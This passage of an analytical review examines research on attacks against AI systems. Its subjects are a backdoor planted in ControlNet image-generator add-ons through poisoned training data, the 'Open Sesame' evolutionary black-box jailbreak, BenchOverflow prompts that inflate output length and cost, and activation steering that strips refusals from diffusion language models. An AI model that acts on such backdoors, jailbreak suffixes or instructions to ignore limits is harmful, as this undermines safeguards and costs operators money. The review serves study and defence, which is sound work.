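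AUC does not depend on how common attacks are, but it averages over all false-alarm rates, most of which are far too high for a busy website. RADAR's other score uses a false-alarm rate of 5%, as in the example. None of the headline scores in the four papers is for a false-alarm rate near 0.1%, and the 200 clean images in the patch test are too few to measure a rate that low.

How much false alarms matter depends on how the detector is used. If one image in ten were altered, as might happen where fraud is common, about two thirds of the hypothetical detector's alarms would be correct. False alarms are also less of a problem if the system can run a second automatic check instead of asking a person to review the image.

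### Hidden behaviour in an image generator

All four detectors check images before they enter a model, so they offer no protection if someone has tampered with the model itself before its users obtain it. Lapid and Dubin (2025) studied this risk in image generators in their paper *Losing Control*. They later renamed it *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion* and presented it at an AAAI conference workshop in 2026.

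The generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a picture appears. A ControlNet is an add-on that lets the user guide the result with another picture, such as an outline drawing. Hugging Face hosts more than 1,100 ControlNets, and anyone can upload one with little or no checking. Lapid and Dubin showed that tampered training data can give a ControlNet a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In their tests, the trigger made the generator ignore the user's text and produce an explicit image. Without the trigger, the ControlNet appeared to work normally. The attack did not change the main generator.

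They tested two versions of the generator Stable Diffusion on two sets of pictures, with 1,000 training images and 100 test images in each case. An attempt counted as successful if a separate classifier rated the output as explicit and the output also resembled the attacker's intended picture. The success rates were:

| Pictures and generator | 1% of training data tampered | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
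| ImageNet, version 1.5 | 91% | 100% | 89% |
| ImageNet, version 2 | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Celebrity faces, version 1.5 | 64% | 96% | 96% |
| Celebrity faces, version 2 | 98% | 74% | 92% |

Ten tampered examples among 1,000 could therefore be enough. Lapid and Dubin overstate the result when they say the attack succeeds more than 90% of the time with 1% of the data tampered with. Only two of the four cases exceeded 90%, and one reached 64%. The success rates also do not rise steadily with the amount of tampered data. For faces with version 2, they fell from 98% to 74% and then rose to 92%. Chance differences between training runs may matter as much as the amount of tampered data.

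The claim that ordinary pictures stay as good as before is also hard to check, because the quality scores include no add-on trained only on clean data. The backdoor depended on the add-on's weight, which users control. Below 0.4 of its full weight, the add-on almost never produced explicit images, but lowering the weight also reduces the guidance that people use a ControlNet for.

In the first version of the paper, Lapid and Dubin called for checks on the content and origin of training data and for tools to find backdoors, but did not test any defence. The later version proposes clean fine-tuning, according to Papernotes' summary of *Backdoors in Conditional Diffusion*. The user trains the add-on further on data they trust, in the hope that the hidden behaviour fades. This suits a company with its own data and computing power better than the many users who download a finished add-on to avoid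 training one.

The new title refers to synthetic data, which developers generate to train other models. *Data-Chain Backdoor* (2025), a later study of open diffusion models, found that a backdoor can spread through such data. The generator reproduces the trigger in its pictures, and a model trained on them can acquire the backdoor. The pictures remain almost as useful for training as clean ones, so a developer who checks only the new model's ordinary performance could easily miss the backdoor.

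## Studies of language models: jailbreaking and excessive output

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and Lapid has studied how this training can fail. A later study examines replies that run on for thousands of tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a language model generates.

### Open Sesame

Lapid, Langberg and Sipper (2023), in *Open Sesame! Universal Black-Box Jailbreaking of Large Language Models*, showed that an evolutionary search, using only a model's replies, could find text that weakened the model's refusals when added to a request. They call the attack "universal" because the same added text works for many different requests. The preprint dates from September 2023. A workshop paper followed in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, and a longer version appeared in the journal *Applied Sciences* that August.

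They tested two small open models from 2023, Meta's Llama 2 7B chat and Vicuna 7B, a Llama model that other researchers had trained further on about 125,000 user conversations. They ran the search on 70% of a public set of harmful requests and tested the result on the other 30%. Each run took 50,000 to 150,000 queries. QuEry Attack typically needed a few hundred for a photograph, but it had to start again for each new one.

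Success rates ranged from 90.7% to 98.4% on Vicuna and from 95.5% to 99.7% on Llama, depending on the set-up. Without the added text, they were 0.6% on Vicuna and 16.3% on Llama. Two of the three averages printed for Vicuna differ by about one percentage point from those calculated from the individual results.

A reply counted as a success if it opened with a set compliant phrase and contained none of a short list of refusal phrases. A reply could pass this test without being harmful or correct. One of the printed successes answers a request for dangerous instructions with advice on baiting garden pests. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues, 2025), which Lapid co-wrote, tested several jailbreaks. Under one of them, two models never used a listed refusal phrase, yet a separate safety classifier rated 57% of one model's replies and 63%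 of the other's as free of harmful content.

It is also unclear how much the evolutionary search contributed. On Vicuna, runs with 50,000 queries and runs with 150,000 both averaged just under 95%. The search may have found all it could within 50,000 queries, or a wide range of added text may have worked on these models. Testing random text of the same length would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the results include only a comparison with no added text.

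Text evolved on the small models also worked on larger ones, succeeding 72% to 87% of the time on Vicuna 13B and 86% to 98% of the time on Llama 13B. The paper gives no success rate without the attack for the larger models, so some of the successes might have occurred anyway. All four models also belong to the same family, which makes transfer easier.

Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that the results may differ for other models and kinds of request. The journal version of *Open Sesame!* (2024) explains that they left out the leading commercial chatbots because the chatbots' developers had invested heavily in resisting attacks, and even white-box methods scored low against them. A second language model might detect the added text because it is gibberish, and so might a filter that measures how predictable text is. Lapid and colleagues did not test either defence, so the success rates apply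 to models without such protection.

### The reviews and the claim to be first

*Applied Sciences* published the anonymous reviews with the article. One reviewer asked for no changes. The other called the idea of a universal jailbreak too ambitious, because developers train models on such different data. This reviewer also found the description of the attacker too short, and asked how filters would affect the results and why two models were enough to generalise from.

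Lapid and colleagues expanded the description of the attacker, added a discussion of ethics and conceded that differences in training data might limit the attack. They defended their choice of models by saying that the models were popular and had been trained differently. Asked how to apply the method to a new model, they replied that it was generic and that any language model would "easily do". They mentioned no new experiments in their replies, and two closely related models provide little support for such a broad claim. The reviewer accepted the revision, and the journal published the article about three weeks after receiving it.

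Part of the disagreement was over the word "universal". The reviewer took it to mean that one text would work on every model, but the article claims only that one text works across requests. The results support this narrower claim for the models tested.

In the conference abstract, Lapid and colleagues say their method is, to their knowledge, "the first automated universal black box jailbreak attack". Two earlier papers from 2023 describe attacks with some of these features. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, published in July by Andy Zou and colleagues, presented an automated, universal attack, but it was white-box because its search used the gradients of open models. The text it found could also work on other models whose internals the search had not used. Natalie Maus and colleagues had an automated black-box method, but used it to mislead image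 and text generators rather than to overcome a chatbot's refusals.

The claim is therefore defensible if "black-box" describes the search itself, but Zou and colleagues came first if it describes only what the attacker knows about the final target. Lapid and colleagues declined to compare success rates with theirs because the two attacks assume such different access. That is consistent with their earlier complaint about comparing white-box and black-box attacks on images, but it doesn't show readers how much giving up the gradients lowers the success rate.

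### Reasons for publishing

Lapid and colleagues recognised that the work could help people produce harmful content. They argued for publishing it anyway because the method was fairly simple, similar ideas were already in print and a determined team could have found it. They judged the immediate extra harm to be limited because many handmade jailbreaks were already in circulation, but they expected the risk to grow as more systems acted on a model's output without human review.

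They also expected developers to block the article's examples without fixing the underlying weakness. They asked whether this weakness could be fixed at all, and whether such attacks should rule out language models for some uses. They mainly recommended continuing to test and strengthen models. They saw promise in adversarial training but did not think it would be enough alone, and they wanted researchers, developers and policymakers to work together. On the personal website, Lapid likewise describes building attacks to expose vulnerabilities, and designing defences against them.

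The case for continued testing holds up better than the success rates, which were measured on two models that developers have long since replaced. Shnaidman and colleagues later tested two newer models, which generate text differently from most chatbots, using Zou and colleagues' method of adding gibberish to a request. Refusals fell only from 97% to 96% on one and from 98% to 97% on the other, while an automated method that rewrites the whole request lowered them to about 35%. The test shows that a high success rate on one kind of model is a poor guide to the rate on another, but not that added gibberish has stopped working in general.

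### Why long replies matter

BenchOverflow (Feiglin and colleagues, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*) measures excessive output, a failure that need not involve forbidden content. A language model usually does a new round of computation for every token it writes, so a long reply occupies expensive hardware for longer. Providers also tend to charge more for output than for input. *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, lists Mistral Large 2 at $6 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens.

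At that price, a reply of 5,000 tokens costs three cents and one of 300 tokens about a fifth of a cent. A million of the longer replies would cost $30,000, compared with $1,800 for a million of the shorter ones. Security researchers call an attack that runs up such bills "denial of wallet". Long replies can also delay or block other people's requests when many users share the same hardware. Feiglin and colleagues give the example of a bank whose support chatbot slows down because an attacker, posing as a customer, keeps asking for rambling answers. The survey points out that providers can also be to blame, since one that charges by the token could profit from making its service wordy.

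Most earlier attacks of this kind needed special access. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes one that uses a model's internals to make its output two to thirteen times as long. Another attack tampers with less than 1% of the training data so that a trigger makes the model produce endless text. BenchOverflow uses only requests that anyone could type into a chatbot.

### How BenchOverflow works

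The benchmark has nine kinds of prompt. The last column of the table gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the nine models tested:

| Kind of prompt | What it asks for | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Change of form | A long text in another format, such as a treaty as a musical score | 6–70% |
| Forced length | A large number of items, such as 1,200 trivia questions | 10–82% |
| Large enumeration | Every member of a vast set, such as all 32-bit numbers | 45–93% |
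| Infinite generation | Text with no end, such as an endless poem | 1–10% |
| Quotation | The full text of a public-domain work | 5–81% |
| Recursive detail | A list with several layers of explanation for each item | 0–24% |
| Role-play | Long scenes or debates between characters | 0–1% |
| Stepwise explanation | Every step of a long procedure | 0–10% |
| Tokenizer stress | Text that uses many tokens, such as rows of emoji | 7–61% |

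Feiglin and colleagues wrote a description of each kind of prompt, with good and bad examples, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate more than 300 prompts from each description. They drew 100 prompts of each kind and ran each one four times on every model. For comparison, they used 100 ordinary requests from a public collection of conversations with assistants. This gave 4,000 replies per model. The models were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

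No reply could exceed 5,000 tokens. The researchers mainly measured the distribution of reply lengths. To summarise how often replies were long, they used the cap-saturation rate, the share of replies that reached 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens. They also checked whether the same prompt gave similar lengths each time, and whether prompts that produced long replies from one model did so with others.

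This measure counts length in absolute terms, so it does not separate padding from long text that the user asked for. Someone who asks for the whole of Thomas Paine's *Common Sense* may want all of it, and a model that supplies it has arguably done its job. The operator's cost is the same either way, but a low score could mean that a model avoids padding or that it fails people who need long text.

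### What the tests found

The benchmark's prompts produced longer replies than ordinary requests on all nine models. Replies to the forced length and tokenizer stress prompts reached the cap most often. Quotation, infinite generation and recursive detail prompts also produced many very long replies, while the other four kinds had more moderate effects. The prompts vary, which may have reduced some averages. For example, one of the quotation prompts asks for the Gettysburg Address, which has fewer than 300 words.

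At least 23% of GPT-5's replies to ordinary requests must have exceeded 1,000 tokens, the lowest of the benchmark's three thresholds, because the replies averaged 1,933 tokens with a maximum of 5,000. This contradicts the statement by Feiglin and colleagues that ordinary requests rarely passed any of the thresholds. It also means that a GPT-5 reply longer than 1,000 tokens is weak evidence that the prompt caused overflow.

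Most models gave replies of similar length each time they received the same prompt. The two Llama models, Gemini and the larger Qwen model were less predictable, and for some prompts their replies varied by more than 1,000 tokens. The 5,000-token cap probably makes the results look steadier than they are, because it cuts replies that would have run to 6,000 and 20,000 tokens to the same length. Reply lengths had a correlation of about 0.7 between the two Llama models, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but only 0.23 between the two Gemma models.

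Refusals were not always short. Some opened with an apology that the task would take too long, offered a brief version and then continued for thousands of tokens, but refusals of large enumerations were often under 1,000 tokens. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to label refusals and found high agreement when they checked 100 of the labels by hand. However, the labeling instructions also counted some partial answers as refusals. A list of 2,000 trivia questions cannot fit into 5,000 tokens, so some of the long "refusals" may have been attempts that ran out of space.

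Feiglin and colleagues suggest that the differences between models come from training, since some developers may reward brevity and others thoroughness. This is plausible, but the study did not compare training methods. They also want models to be "proportionate in what they say" as well as capable and aligned, which extends alignment from what a model should refuse to how much it should write.

### The reminder to be concise

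As a simple remedy, the researchers also tested adding to each prompt a fixed sentence that asks for a concise, precise response. This shortened replies to the benchmark's prompts on all nine models. It worked best on role-play, infinite generation and some of the recursive prompts, and least well on tokenizer stress. According to the abstract in Feiglin and colleagues' journal record, it reduced the share of very long replies for "several strategies", while the preprint's abstract says it did so for all nine strategies on most models.

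The most detailed figures are for ordinary requests, where they show what the reminder costs. GPT-5-mini again acted as judge and decided whether each reply fully answered the request:

| Model | Average tokens, without and with reminder | Fully answered, without and with reminder |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933, 1,365 | 93.2%, 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 310, 112 | 90.2%, 76.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647, 51 | 93.2%, 54.8% |
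| Llama 3.1 8B | 465, 150 | 62.5%, 47.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 453, 146 | 62.0%, 47.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1,301, 152 | 85.8%, 45.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 796, 108 | 88.5%, 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 454, 148 | 64.0%, 53.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 950, 70 | 78.2%, 32.8% |

Eight of the nine models gave fewer full answers, with drops of 11 to 45 percentage points. Most of the lost full answers became partial answers rather than useless ones. Feiglin and colleagues consider this loss acceptable where predictable length matters most, but few operators would want to add such a reminder to every request. The exact losses are uncertain because the published instructions to the judge have a place for the reply but not for the user's request.

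GPT-5 lost nothing, but its replies also shrank the least. OpenAI's token counts include hidden reasoning, which may explain both the high starting figure and the small reduction. The method of counting tokens also differs between models, so comparisons are rough.

The study did not test prompts written to cancel the brevity reminder. A user who wants to waste a company's money could ask the model to ignore any request for brevity. A hard limit on output is more dependable because it doesn't rely on the model following an instruction, although it can cut off useful answers and doesn't limit the number of requests. BenchOverflow models an attack that leaves such limits in place, so its results matter most for services with high limits or none.

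The tests also leave out agents, document-retrieval systems and multi-turn conversations. Newer attacks target the reasoning that some models write before they answer. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* describes one that produced an average of 18,759 tokens, six to seven times as many as ordinary requests. Another hides decoy problems in public documents that a model consults. It increased reasoning by up to 46 times while the answers stayed correct, so a user would see nothing wrong. A benchmark that uses only plain prompts and stops at 5,000 tokens would miss most of the extra output from such attacks.

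### Refusals in diffusion language models

Shnaidman and colleagues studied masked diffusion language models, which start from a blanked-out reply and fill it in over several steps instead of writing one token after another. They found that a single pattern in the models' internal activity largely controls whether they refuse. Using white-box access to suppress this pattern cut refusals of 100 harmful requests from 97–98% to 0–7% on two models. The share of replies that a safety classifier rated harmless fell from almost all to at most 20%. The pattern carried over between English and Chinese within the same model, but had no measurable effect on Llama 3, which writes one token at a time. The researchers say that any use of the method outside research should come with access controls and monitoring.
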